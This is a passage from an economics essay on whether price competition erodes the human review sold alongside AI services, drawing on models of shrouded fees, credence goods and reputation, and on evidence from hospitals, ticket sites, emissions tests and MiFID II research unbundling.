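The effect on quality also depends on what companies compete over. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models two companies that adapt the same provider's AI with their own data. Lower prices reduce what each company earns from a better product, so it has less reason to invest in one. In the model, policies that strengthen price competition help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Policies that strengthen competition over quality, such as stopping companies from exaggerating what their AI can do, always help consumers. Companies competing over the quality of human review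 could offer a choice between a doctor who reads for four minutes and one who reads for ten. The extra six minutes would cost about $12 in pay, and informed buyers would choose them whenever the added accuracy was worth more than that.

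## What happens when buyers overlook human review?

Buyers can weigh human review against its cost only if they think about it before choosing a service. Some compare headline prices and ignore the rest, like hotel guests who choose a room by its nightly rate and later pay for parking. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), Gabaix and Laibson use hotels to explain why competition may not correct this mistake.

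In their example, a room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Each guest also spends $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which cost Hilton nothing, but no guest thinks about these extras when booking. Competition pushes Hilton's total revenue down to its costs, so it advertises rooms at $80. A rival called Transparent then offers rooms at $100 with free extras, and tells everyone what Hilton charges for them. It wins no customers, because a guest who hears the warning can still book Hilton for $80 and avoid the extras, for instance by bringing a cell phone. If she would pay $10 to be spared that inconvenience, staying at Hilton is equivalent to spending $90, which is $10 less than Transparent's price.

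If either hotel educates the guest, Hilton loses the $20 she would have spent on extras and Transparent gains nothing, so neither has a reason to do so, even if advertising is free. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". The price of the extras is a shrouded attribute, one that a company could reveal cheaply but hides. A naive buyer ignores it when choosing, while an informed buyer assumes that a hidden price is high and takes that into account. If every buyer were informed, companies would therefore publish their prices.

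The curse holds only if enough guests are naive, because their spending on extras pays for the cheap room. If 60% are naive, extras bring in an average of $12 a guest and the room costs $88. An informed guest's total is then $98, counting $10 for her inconvenience, which is less than she would pay at Transparent. If only 40% are naive, the room costs $92, her total is $102, and Transparent can win her. In general, companies can keep a price hidden when the naive share of buyers exceeds e/p, where e is the cost of avoiding the extra and p is the most a company can charge for it. For the hotel, that threshold is 10/20, or half.

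### When buyers overlook the price of review

Suppose people choose an AI service by the price of its answers and think about a doctor only after reading something worrying. As in the 1,000-buyer example, an answer costs the company $1 and a review costs it $10. If the company charges $30 for a review and 30% of users buy one, it makes an average of $6 per user on reviews, which more than covers the cost of giving the answers away. It will want to keep its doctors and offer a review straight after the answer.

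A rival that charges $1 for answers and $10 for reviews could warn people about the $30 fee. But users of the free service might then keep the free answer and ask a pharmacist about it, just as Hilton's guests bring their own phones. In that case, the rival would have paid for the warning without gaining any customers.

Companies have a stronger reason to mention human review if buyers don't know about it and would gladly pay for it. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017) show in *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* that competing companies will reveal an extra if the value buyers overlook is at least as large as the most the companies can charge for it. Buyers who learn about such an extra find the product more attractive, so a company can win customers by telling them. For example, someone who would value a doctor's opinion at $35 is more likely to choose a service if she learns that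 it offers one for $30.

Existing services fit this account only partly. Doctronic's visits probably earn a wide margin over the doctor's pay, but Doctronic, Counsel and Amazon all advertise their fees. Users who overlook those fees do so because they aren't thinking about a doctor yet. Gabaix and Laibson get very similar results from a version of their model in which everyone can see the prices but naive buyers don't think about them. Lara Translate comes closer to hiding a price, because customers must request a quote for a linguist. MotaWord publishes its rate, which suggests that Lara could do the same at little cost.

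Selling upgrades can raise profits even when customers aren't misled about the price. *A Model of Add-on Pricing* (Ellison, 2003) describes two companies that each sell a basic product and an upgrade. Customers guess the upgrade's price correctly, but see it only after making the effort to visit the seller. Some customers are "cheapskates" who react strongly to prices and never upgrade. A company that cuts its basic price attracts a disproportionate number of them, so it gains less from the cut.

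Ellison's formulas show how much hiding the upgrade's price can raise profits. Suppose cheapskates are half of all customers and are four times as sensitive to price as the rest, who value the upgrade at $18. The upgrade costs the companies nothing to supply. If they advertise both prices, they earn $5 on each basic product and $20 on each upgraded one. If they advertise only the basic price, they earn $4.40 and $22.40, and their average profit rises from $12.50 to $13.40. When the two groups are much more alike, everyone buys the upgrade and hiding its price doesn't change profits.

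Users of AI services differ widely in what they would pay for a professional, so the result could apply to them. If Lara cut its $9.99 plan to $7, many of the new subscribers would probably be people who never pay for a linguist. A human tier could therefore soften price competition and help to pay for itself. But in the simplest version of Ellison's model, each company would do better by advertising both prices. For the result to hold, something else must keep companies from doing so, such as customers who would buy nothing if they knew the full price.

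### When buyers overlook the AI's mistakes

Buyers may overlook the losses from mistakes that nobody catches. Suppose a reviewed service costs $11. An unreviewed one costs $1 but gives the buyer a 1% chance of losing $1,400, an expected loss of $14. Review would prevent that loss. Naive buyers compare only the prices and choose the unreviewed service, although its total expected cost is $15. The company that reviews its answers can't match the $1 price and loses those buyers.

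A warning works better here than it did for Transparent. A buyer who learns about the $14 will move to the reviewed service and save $4, unless she can protect herself for less than $10. A shopkeeper, for example, might spend $6 of a bilingual employee's time checking a translation.

| Buyer | Prices she compares | Her choice | Her full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | $1 and $11 | Unreviewed | $15 |
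| Informed, with no cheap protection | $15 and $11 | Reviewed | $11 |
| Informed, can protect herself for $6 | $7 and $11 | Unreviewed | $7 |

The shopkeeper is right to stay with the unreviewed service, since her employee catches the errors for less than a linguist would charge. But the company that paid to warn her gains nothing. If most shopkeepers have such an employee, warnings win few customers, and shopkeepers without one may never be warned. The naive choice can also be right. If the expected loss were $6 instead of $14, the unreviewed service would cost $7 in total, still less than the reviewed one.

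Hilton collects $20 in extras from each naive guest, and competition makes it return that money through a lower room price. When all guests are naive, each pays a total of $100 for a room that costs $100. The AI company receives none of the $14 that each naive customer loses, so it has no such revenue to return. Each naive buyer ends up $4 worse off than with the reviewed service, and nobody gains that $4.

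Refrigerators are a closer comparison than hotels, because buyers pay the power company rather than the manufacturer for electricity. Gabaix and Laibson cite Hausman and Joskow's finding that people respond far more to an appliance's purchase price than to its running costs. Manufacturers of wasteful refrigerators can therefore win these customers just by charging less upfront, without profiting from the electricity.

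A company selling reviewed answers could charge buyers up to $15 after warning them. But those buyers could go to any other reviewed service, and competition among these services would bring the price back to $11. If each warning cost $2, the company that paid for it would lose money while its rivals gained customers. Companies are therefore likely to warn too little, even when the warnings are true and buyers would act on them.

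A company that sells review separately has more reason to warn its users. At $13 a review, it makes $3 on each user it persuades to buy one, whereas a company with no human tier has nothing to sell a worried user. A warning on the home page might send people to a rival that doesn't warn them, so a company selling reviews would do better to put the warning beside the answer, next to an offer of a doctor's review. It may also exaggerate the risk, and a user whose question carries an expected loss of $4 wastes $9 if a warning frightens her into paying $13.

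People learn from experience about fees faster than about errors. Gabaix and Laibson cite work by Agarwal and colleagues, who found that bank customers pay fewer extra fees the longer they stay with the bank. Customers can see each fee they pay on their statements. But if each user has a 1-in-100 chance of losing $1,400 to an error, about 99 in 100 lose nothing and may conclude that they never needed a review. Users learn even less if they can't recognise an error.

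### Can hidden costs keep a free service profitable?

In the hotel example, hotels compete for guests by cutting room rates until they have given up all the profit from the extras. Heidhues and colleagues study what happens when a price floor, often around zero, stops the headline price from falling that far. American law in effect stops mutual funds from paying people to join, because the money would come out of existing investors' shares. A credit-card company could pay people to sign up, but many would take the money and use another card.

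A free AI service is probably near a price floor, because a company that paid people $1 to use its chatbot would attract many who only wanted the dollar. If paid extras bring in an average of $1 a user and a conversation costs seven cents, the company can keep 93 cents without fearing that a rival will undercut it. But rivals can compete in other ways, such as offering a better AI or more free use. Amazon's free message visits for Prime subscribers, for example, are close to a negative price. The floor therefore protects profits less than it would if companies competed only on price.

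Whether companies reveal their hidden charges then depends on how many companies there are and how good the product is. Suppose ten companies have equal shares of a market. Each gives its AI away, spends $1 per customer and collects $6 through subscription renewals that the customer forgot about. It makes $5 on each of its own customers, or 50 cents per customer in the market. If the product is worth $3 more to customers than their next-best alternative, one company can reveal the charges, ask just under $3 in total and win everybody. It will do so because it would then make almost $2 per customer in the market.

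With only two companies, each earns $2.50 per customer in the market, and neither will reveal its charges. If the product is worth only 80 cents more than the alternative but costs $1 to supply, customers who knew the true price would never pay enough to cover that cost, so no company reveals its charges, however many companies compete.

In the model by Heidhues and colleagues, companies stay silent about hidden charges if s(f + a − c) ≥ v − u − c. Here s is a company's market share, f is the price floor, a is the largest charge it can hide, c is its cost per customer, v is the product's value, and u is what customers would get from their next-best alternative. With ten companies, the left side is 0.1 × (0 + 6 − 1) = 0.5 and the right side is 3 − 1 = 2, so the condition fails and the charges are revealed. Competition can therefore expose hidden charges on a useful product, but not on a wasteful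 one.

A better product can even help a worse one survive. If reviewed services sell at cost, customers who learn about the free service's hidden charges will switch to a reviewed one, and the company that revealed the charges will earn nothing from the switch. The worse product stays profitable because naive buyers keep using it after informed buyers leave. Heidhues and colleagues see this pattern in mutual funds. The number of actively managed funds in the United States grew from 426 in 1975 to 7,223 in 2012, although many researchers think that cheap index funds, which arrived soon after 1975, are better value.

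A company may still educate customers about human review if it can provide it at a lower cost than its rivals. In the ten-company example, a company that could supply reviewed answers for 60 cents less than its rivals would earn up to 60 cents on each customer it educated, compared with the 50 cents it makes by staying quiet. With only a 40-cent advantage, it would earn more by staying quiet. Vanguard, which specialises in index funds, has explained the importance of fees to investors for decades. In 1999 it spent only $8 million on advertising while managing $442 billion, or about $18 for every million dollars it managed.

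All of this requires the company to earn revenue from the error costs that buyers overlook. A free service whose users never pay for anything loses seven cents on each conversation, even if errors cost each user $14. Overlooked errors help it win customers without reviewing its answers, but it needs another source of revenue to survive.

### How low headline prices favour low quality

Hidden charges can also mislead buyers who compare products on both price and quality. In the model in *Excessive Competition for Headline Prices* (Inderst and Obradovits, 2016), such buyers choose the product with the most quality per dollar of headline price. Suppose a good product is worth $20 and costs $14 to make, while a poor one is worth $10 and costs $8. If both sell at cost, the good one offers more quality per dollar (1.43 against 1.25) and leaves its buyers $6 better off, compared with $2 for the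 poor one.

Suppose both companies collect $4 in hidden charges and compete by cutting their headline prices by $4. The good product appears to cost $10 and the poor one $4, so the poor one seems to offer more quality per dollar, 2.5 against 2. The total prices and the $6 difference between them haven't changed, but the difference looks larger next to $4 than next to $8.

Any useful service that is free has infinite quality per dollar. People can't choose strictly by that ratio, or nobody would pay for a better AI plan. But it suggests why a reviewed service may find it harder to compete with a free rival than with one that charges $5, even if the price difference is the same.

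Inderst and Obradovits say the same argument applies when companies shift the costs of a faulty product onto customers. If an AI company had to repay its customers' expected losses of $14, it would need to charge $15 for an unreviewed answer and would lose customers to the reviewed service, which charges $11. It can charge $1 only because its customers bear the losses.

This model gives high-quality companies more reason to expose hidden charges than Gabaix and Laibson's does. Exposure raises everyone's headline prices, which makes differences in quality matter more. With the product values above and hidden charges of $7, a company selling the good product would expose the charges if four-fifths of buyers compared products, but not if only half did. When the company would expose them, that threat leads its rival to sell the good product too, so no company ever needs to carry it out. A lack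 of advertisements about AI errors is therefore weak evidence that companies can safely ignore those errors.

A provider of human-reviewed AI should have an even stronger reason to warn buyers than the good company in the model, because it has no income from hidden charges to lose. The company in the model gives up that income when it exposes its rival's hidden charges. However, the provider would have to pay for its warning, whereas exposure is free in the model.

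### Field tests of hidden fees

StubHub, an American website for reselling event tickets, tested hidden fees on several million visitors in August 2015. It showed half its US visitors prices that included all fees. The other half saw the fees, about 15% of the ticket price, only at checkout. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020), in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, found that hiding the fees made visitors 14.1% more likely to buy and raised revenue by almost 21%.

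StubHub visitors who didn't see the fees until checkout were 19% more likely to select a ticket, but 45% less likely to complete the purchase once they got there. Buyers who overlook an AI's errors don't get this last chance to reconsider, because the errors don't appear at checkout. Experience helped StubHub's visitors only slightly. Hiding the fees raised revenue by 15% among people who had recently visited the site at least ten times, compared with 22% among new visitors.

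StubHub ran an earlier test in 2012 that randomly assigned games instead of visitors. The company showed full prices for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer games, and visitors were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for those games. With so few games, that estimate is much less certain than the 2015 results.

Hidden fees don't always increase sales. Blake and colleagues describe an experiment by Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues that tested hiding a German cinema's surcharge for 3D films until checkout, with more than 34,000 online customers. Hiding the surcharge led more customers to start a purchase, but more also dropped out, and the two effects cancelled out.

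StubHub's buyers also chose better seats when they saw the fees late, and spent 5.4% more per purchase. This doesn't contradict Inderst and Obradovits, because StubHub's fee was a percentage of the price. Hiding it made a $100 ticket look $15 cheaper and a $300 ticket look $45 cheaper, so expensive seats looked like better value. With AI services, the hidden drawback is in the cheap product, whose unreviewed answers contain the errors. Buyers who overlook those errors would therefore choose less human review.

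Sellers on the auction site eBay can hide part of a price in the shipping charge. In *A Test of the Revenue Equivalence Theorem using Field Experiments on eBay*, Hossain and Morgan ran 80 auctions, half for music CDs and half for Xbox games. They varied the opening bid and the shipping charge but kept the total the same, so a bidder who paid attention to both had no reason to prefer either arrangement. Yet they found, in *plus shipping and handling* (2006), that a low opening bid with high shipping attracted more bidders and more revenue, as long as the shipping charge wasn't excessive.

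Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010) found in *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression* that raising a hidden shipping charge increased sellers' revenue, but that sellers with low charges did better by disclosing them. This is encouraging for human review, because a service that has people check its answers is like a seller with low shipping charges. It should gain by publishing its error rate, provided buyers notice the number and believe it.

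Disclosure can also raise prices. In January 2019, after the European Commission demanded clearer prices, Airbnb began including cleaning fees in the prices it showed visitors from the EU. Cleaning fees and other charges can add as much as 25% to the cost of a rental, according to Fortune. Tran, Madio and colleagues (2026), in *Cleanin’ It Up*, studied how hosts in London responded. Hosts with more European guests cut their cleaning fees by about 1% to 1.5% relative to other hosts. But hosts who charged low fees or none now looked cheaper by comparison, and those who gained most from this raised their prices by 6% to 7% relative to the rest. Many hosts had apparently overlooked their competitors' fees, just as guests had.

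AI companies might respond in the same way if they all had to publish their customers' expected losses. A company selling reviewed answers at $11 would see that a rival's $1 service costs buyers $15 once those losses are included, and might raise its own price to $13 if few others offered review. Naive buyers who switched to it would still save $2, but informed buyers who had been paying $11 would pay $2 more for the same review.

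## What happens when buyers cannot judge human review?

A buyer who knows that human review is worth paying for still has to work out whether she got it. She sees the words "checked by a doctor" but not how long the doctor spent. Ten minutes of a family doctor's time costs about $19.60 in pay, and a ten-second glance costs about 33 cents. She gets the same answer from a careful review as from a glance if the AI was right, and if it was wrong, she may never find out or may blame the result on bad luck.

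Buyers therefore can't judge the quality of human review, even after the purchase. Economists call such products credence goods, because buyers have to take them on trust. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) give car repairs, medical treatment and taxi rides in an unknown city as examples. A garage can do too little work, do too much, or charge for work it never did. A company that sells nominal review, a check in name only, does too little work and charges for a full review.

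Customers can see some of a reviewer's work. A doctor who joins a chat at Counsel and asks about a particular drug has evidently read something, and a customer can compare the text from Lara's linguist with the AI's version. But a reviewer who agrees with the AI changes nothing, whether she read every line or none, so customers cannot tell an honest review from a nominal one. This will happen more often as the AI improves.

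### Why honest review needs a profit margin

George Akerlof explained in 1970 how hidden quality can ruin a market, using the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average car for sale gets worse and buyers lower their offers.

The same can happen to human review. Suppose a proper review again costs $10 and is worth $15 to the buyer, while a nominal one costs $1 and is worth nothing. If 60% of reviews are proper, a buyer who knows this but cannot tell which ones are will pay at most $9. Companies that review properly then lose $1 on each sale and leave the market, and only nominal review remains. Proper review can survive only if it makes up at least two-thirds of the market, since buyers will not pay $10 for a review otherwise.

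In Akerlof's model, buyers know the average quality. If buyers instead trust the label, they may keep paying $12 for nominal review for years. Human review would then disappear while the human tier stayed open and continued to sell well.

A company's reputation can prevent this, but only if the reputation earns it money. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) studies sellers who care only about profit and whom no court will punish. Klein and Leffler assume that when a company cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and stops buying from it. Even with this assumption, which favours honesty, companies cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of honest work. At that price the company makes no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing when its customers leave.

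The price has to include a premium above cost. In the review example, a company saves $9 each time it does only a nominal review. Suppose a customer buys one review a year, the interest rate is 5%, and an honest company earns a premium of m dollars on each review. Her future business is then worth m/0.05 to that company. A cheating company earns m + 9 per review, but only until its customers find out. If the chance of discovery is d each year, her business is worth (m + 9)/(0.05 + d) to the cheating company. Honest review is therefore more profitable when m is more than 0.45/d.

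| Chance of discovery each year | Premium needed | Price of an honest review |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.45 | $10.45 |
| 10% | $4.50 | $14.50 |
| 5% | $9 | $19 |
| 1% | $45 | $55 |

The top row shows Klein and Leffler's case, where the premium is trivial. But buyers won't pay more than $15, so once the chance of discovery falls below 9% a year, no price they would accept is high enough to keep the company honest. A patient whose AI answers are nearly always right could easily use a service whose human review is only nominal for a decade without noticing.

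Price competition lowers the premium. Suppose the chance of discovery is 10% and an honest company charges $14.50. A rival offers "doctor-reviewed" answers for $12, and the honest company matches that price. This cuts its premium to $2, so honesty is worth $40 per customer and cheating about $73. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers know what honest work costs and would distrust a $12 review. Real customers comparing two services with the same label are more likely to see the cheaper one as a bargain.

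Companies can also earn trust by spending money they can recover only if customers stay. Klein and Leffler argue that heavy advertising signals honesty for this reason, regardless of its content. Intuit, with its large human tier, would lose far more from a scandal over nominal review than a start-up with six months of cash left, which may not expect to survive until customers find out.

*Quality-Ensuring Profits* describes forces that can keep a company honest even without future sales. Some buyers may be able to see quality, buyers may occasionally spot a flaw, or the law may punish fraud. In the review example, a company with 300 customers and a price of $15 makes $1,500 from proper review and $4,200 from nominal review. Nominal review becomes less profitable only if at least 193 of the 300 customers would notice the poor quality and refuse to buy.

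### Laboratory markets for expert services

Dulleck and colleagues tested several of these forces with 936 students, who traded in groups of four sellers and four buyers for 16 rounds. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or major, and only the seller could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and fixed only minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both. A solution was worth 10 points to the buyer, and anyone who didn't trade received 1.6.

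In some groups, buyers could see which treatment they had received, and in others, the rules forced sellers to solve the problem, as a perfectly enforced liability law would. The experiment also varied whether buyers could compare all four sellers' prices or had to deal with one seller chosen at random. The table covers the groups in which buyers couldn't recognise sellers from earlier rounds. Its last column gives the share of possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved together.

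| Rule | Price competition | Average price paid | Major problems given the cheap treatment | Gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 7.08 | 53% | 18% |
| None | Yes | 5.35 | 73% | 13% |
| Buyers see the treatment | No | 6.44 | 60% | 16% |
| Buyers see the treatment | Yes | 5.19 | 53% | 34% |
| Sellers must solve the problem | No | 7.77 | Impossible | 84% |
| Sellers must solve the problem | Yes | 5.42 | Impossible | 92% |

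Competition cut prices by roughly a quarter but had no consistent effect on cheating. The rise in cheating from 53% to 73% was not statistically significant, and the rate fell slightly in the groups that could see the treatment. Where sellers had to solve the problem, competition gave buyers the same result for less money.

Showing buyers which treatment they had received did little, although theory predicts that it should work as well as liability. A buyer could see that she had received the cheap treatment, but she didn't know beforehand whether she needed the expensive one. A timestamp showing that a doctor spent 40 seconds on an AI's answer might have the same weakness, since 40 seconds is enough for some questions.

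The market also did not collapse, contrary to Akerlof's prediction. With no rules and no competition, buyers traded 45% of the time, even though they earned an average of 1.0 point a round and would have earned 1.6 by staying out. Some of their trust was justified, because 27% of sellers gave the right treatment in every round. Reviewers may be at least as conscientious, particularly doctors with a professional code. But honest sellers and overly trusting buyers together make it easier for dishonest sellers to survive.

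Those sellers set their own prices even when they faced no competition. *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013) reports a comparison more relevant to the question about AI services. In the main experiment, 256 participants played the same game, and buyers could always choose among four sellers whom they could recognise from earlier rounds. In half the groups, sellers set their own prices. In the other half, the experimenters fixed prices at 4 points for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, so sellers earned a profit of 2 points on either.

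Over the first nine rounds, sellers gave the cheap treatment to 28% of buyers with major problems when prices were fixed, and to 61% when sellers competed on price. Sellers who had cheated won customers back with discounts. Their average asking price for the expensive treatment fell from 7.30 before they first cheated to 6.04 afterwards, barely enough to cover its cost. Under price competition, buyers returned to cheating sellers more often than they did at fixed prices.

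The margin didn't have to be large, since the rate of cheating hardly changed when the experimenters fixed prices a point lower, halving the profit on proper treatment. In the markets with price competition, more information didn't reduce cheating. Sellers cheated 63% of the time when buyers could see how sellers had treated everyone else, compared with 58% when buyers knew only their own history. The difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the hope that customer ratings would solve the problem.

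*Price Competition and Reputation in Markets for Experience Goods* reports a related experiment with goods whose quality buyers discover after the purchase. Price competition also lowered efficiency here, because buyers gave too little attention to sellers' reputations. Mimra and colleagues describe this loss as small, and it was about half as large as the loss in their own experiment. Price competition seems to do more damage when quality is hidden. Buyers in the Mimra experiment still learned after each round whether the treatment had worked, which is more than most people learn when they buy a review of an AI's answer.

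### Hospitals that competed with and without fixed prices

England has tried competition between hospitals under both kinds of pricing. From 1991, local health authorities bought care from hospitals, which competed for their contracts mainly on price. The authorities had little information about quality. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003) followed hospitals until 1999 and measured competition by the number of rivals within 30 minutes' drive. Governments promoted competition until 1995, then played it down, and discouraged it after 1997, so the study could compare the same places under different policies.

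More competition was associated with shorter waiting times and more deaths after heart attacks. The authorities could easily see waiting times but not the death rate from heart attacks. Propper and colleagues conclude that hospitals facing competition cut the quality that nobody was measuring.

In 2006 the government reintroduced competition between hospitals, with each hospital receiving a fixed fee for each treatment. Patients could choose among at least four or five hospitals, and the government began to publish information on quality. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) found that heart-attack deaths then fell faster where hospitals had more competition. In an area one standard deviation more competitive than average, the death rate fell by an extra 0.31 percentage points a year, from an average of 13.82%, so each year added about three survivors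 per 1,000 patients.

*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) found a similar result in data from 160 hospitals. Before the reform, heart-attack death rates were higher in areas with more competition, and afterwards they were lower. Patients in those areas also had shorter stays, at no extra cost. Both studies treat heart-attack deaths as a sign of how well the whole hospital is run, because these patients rarely choose their hospital.

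Besides the change in how the government set prices, patients after 2006 had information that the health authorities of the 1990s lacked. Family doctors could help them use it, because a doctor who refers many patients with the same condition can learn which hospital treats them well, even if each patient has the operation only once. A London School of Economics analysis found that a hospital whose death rate was one percentage point lower attracted about 5% more patients.

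The evidence from the 1990s is also weaker than the contrast suggests, because most researchers think hospitals had little money at stake then. In a *BMJ* review of the studies of both periods, Bevan and Skellern question whether they support extending competition further.

Evidence from American hospitals partly supports the idea that the margin matters. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals fixed prices, and most studies find that competition for its patients saves lives. Cooper and colleagues cite an exception in California, where more competition went with more deaths. The researchers who found it blamed Medicare for paying too little for heart-attack care. A hospital that loses money on each heart-attack patient has no reason to compete for more.

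### When the customer wants a lax check

Fixed prices don't help if customers prefer a lenient inspection. New York State requires emissions tests on cars and licenses private garages to do them at a set price, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed all 28 million computer-based tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the car's model, age and mileage. Only 7% of cars failed, so each additional competitor turned a little over one in every hundred failures into a pass.

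Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, had no customers to lose, and they didn't become more lenient when there were other garages nearby. Garages that served the public had good reason to please their customers. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, and a regular customer can be worth thousands of dollars a year in repairs. New garages were the most likely to become more lenient when they faced competition.

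Some vehicle inspections also happen in name only. A covert audit in Salt Lake City in 2001 found that nearly 10% of garages tested one car in place of another. In Atlanta, inspectors used data from clean cars to pass 1,400 faulty ones within five months. Bennett and colleagues cite studies from California, Mexico and New York estimating that garages fraudulently pass between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail. New York audits every garage at least once a year, and in 2010 it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

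Unlike these drivers, most people who pay for a doctor's opinion want it to be right, but some customers just want a signature. A patient may have decided on antibiotics before the chat began, a taxpayer may hope that nobody questions her home office deduction, and an importer may need a linguist's name on safety instructions he will never read. These customers will favour reviewers who approve quickly, and other people will bear part of the harm.

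Other research finds that competition makes companies more honest. Rasch and Waibel (2015), in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, used data from the German Automobile Association, which regularly checks the reliability of garages. Garages with more competition were less likely to charge for work they hadn't done. Garages that were in financial trouble or had little concern for their reputation were more likely to do so, which fits Klein and Leffler's argument about future profits.

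CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* describes a study in which companies under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. Companies that misbehaved went on to lose ground to their rivals, but only if they faced strong competition. That penalty depends on customers finding out about the misconduct and leaving.

### Why airlines stayed safe

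Airlines are the best-known case of fierce price competition without a visible loss of safety. In 1978 Congress freed American airlines to set their own fares. Critics feared that airlines would cut maintenance, because passengers can't judge it any better than patients can judge a doctor's reading. But accident rates continued their long decline. Better aircraft and navigation explain some of the decline, and safety might have improved even faster at higher fares. The economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, particularly among smaller airlines.

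Passengers can't see how well an airline maintains its planes, but when one crashes, the public hears about it within hours, and federal investigators publish the cause. The airline loses an expensive aircraft, faces claims from families and pays more for insurance. Deregulation also left the safety rules in place, so an airline can't legally compete by skipping inspections. Pilots are also on board and can refuse to fly a plane they think is unsafe.

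In 1996, a plane flown by the low-cost airline ValuJet crashed, killing 110 people, after a contractor mishandled old oxygen generators that were then loaded as cargo. Regulators grounded the airline within weeks. It resumed flying that autumn and a year later took the name of AirTran, a smaller airline it had bought. Klein and Leffler assume that a cheating company can't come back under a new name, but an AI start-up could do this much more easily than an airline.

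### Which of these markets AI services resemble

Medical AI services look most like the English hospitals of the 1990s. They compete on price and on features that customers can see, such as a short wait for the doctor, while thoroughness is harder to advertise. A company under pressure will therefore be tempted to cut the time doctors spend on each review before it lets customers wait longer. The main difference is that the reviewer is a named doctor who could lose her licence, so she may refuse to approve what she hasn't read. Her employer can still give her so many cases that she has to choose between reading carefully and keeping up.

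A missed diagnosis also gets much less attention than a crash. It harms one person, perhaps months later, and her next doctor may not know that an AI and a reviewer were involved. No family doctor compares review services for users, as English doctors did with hospitals. An employer or insurer that bought reviews for 50,000 people could compare them, because it would see enough cases to notice that one service missed more diagnoses than another.

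Business buyers of translation are better protected. They buy repeatedly, and some have staff or foreign partners who read the language and complain about mistakes. Such a customer might discover within a year that the review was nominal, and a premium of 45 cents on a $10 review would then be enough. A shop that has a contract translated into a language nobody there reads lacks this protection, and it may need a linguist most.

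Tax review falls in between. A customer may never learn of a missed credit, but if the return claims too much, the tax authority may write to her, and she will then question the expert's review. Customers like large refunds, so a reviewer who finds a missed credit can show them a benefit. Telling a customer that an expected deduction is doubtful brings the reviewer less commercial gain. Competition may therefore preserve the checks that raise refunds better than those that lower them.

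Outsiders could make nominal review easier to discover. A consumer group could collect AI answers that it knows to be wrong, buy reviews of them as an ordinary customer and publish how many errors each service missed, much as the German Automobile Association does with garages. In the example above, raising the yearly chance of discovery from 1% to 50% would cut the premium needed for honest review from $45 to 90 cents.

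## What happened when other human services were priced separately?

Consumer AI is too new to show what happens to human review over ten or twenty years, but older industries offer some evidence. Investment research, financial advice, petrol-station attendants and checked baggage were once included in the price of something else, and they fared very differently after regulators or companies priced them separately.

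### Investment research after MiFID II

Before 2018, European fund managers rarely got a bill for analysts' research on companies. Brokers sent them the research and recovered the cost through trading commissions, which the fund managers paid out of their clients' savings. In January 2018, MiFID II, an EU law on financial markets, required brokers to price research separately from trading. Fund managers then had to pay for it from their own profits or from an account that openly charged their clients.

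When investment research was priced separately from trading, most fund managers chose to pay for it themselves instead of charging their clients, and then bought less. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 40 firms for *Implementing MiFID II* and found they had cut their budgets for outside research on shares by 20% to 30%. Investors in those firms' UK-managed share portfolios saved about £70 million in the first half of 2018. The managers said they could still get the research they needed, which suggests they had been using their clients' money to buy some research they didn't value.

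The number of analysts fell by much less than the budgets. *Should information be sold separately?* (Guo and Mota, 2021) found that fewer analysts covered each European company after the change, and that large companies accounted for most of the loss. Columbia Business School's *Unbundling of Analyst Research* (2020), a summary of an earlier version of the paper, puts the average fall at 7.67% compared with American companies. Forecasts also became more accurate, because inaccurate analysts dropped out and those who stayed improved.

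Large companies lost more analysts than small ones, but they could spare them. Amzallag, Guagliano and Lo Passo (2021), in *MiFID II research unbundling*, cite an estimate that companies worth more than €3.5 billion lost about 1.5 of their 18 to 20 analysts, while small companies lost about 0.2 of their four or five. Losing an analyst matters much more to a company that has only one than to a company that has 19. Fang, Hope and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of MiFID II on Sell-Side Analysts, Buy-Side Analysts, and Firms*, counted 238 European companies, nearly 8% of their sample, that had at least one analyst in 2017 and none in 2018. These companies tended to be small and young. But Amzallag and colleagues, who define small companies differently, found that small companies' risk of losing all coverage had not risen relative to that of larger ones.

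*MiFID II Unbundling and Sell Side Analyst Research* (Lang, Pinto and Sul, 2019) found that accurate, experienced and senior analysts were more likely to leave brokers for fund managers. Fang and colleagues also found evidence that European fund managers employed more analysts of their own after 2018, and that these analysts asked more questions when companies presented their results. The fall in brokers' research overstates the fall in human research, because part of the work moved inside large firms, where other investors can't read it.

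London's stock exchange shows what can happen when someone other than the reader funds analysts' research. Fu, Jenkinson and colleagues (2023), in *Research unbundling and market liquidity*, compared its Main Market with AIM, its less regulated market for smaller companies. After research was priced separately, the average number of analysts per company fell from 9.1 to 8.0 on the Main Market. On AIM it rose by 6.3%, though from only about 1.5. Every AIM company must retain a "nominated adviser", and these advisers often publish research on the companies they advise. This rule probably explains only part of the increase, since analysts also moved from large companies to small ones as demand for research on large ones fell. Advisers also have a reason to write favourably about the companies that pay them.

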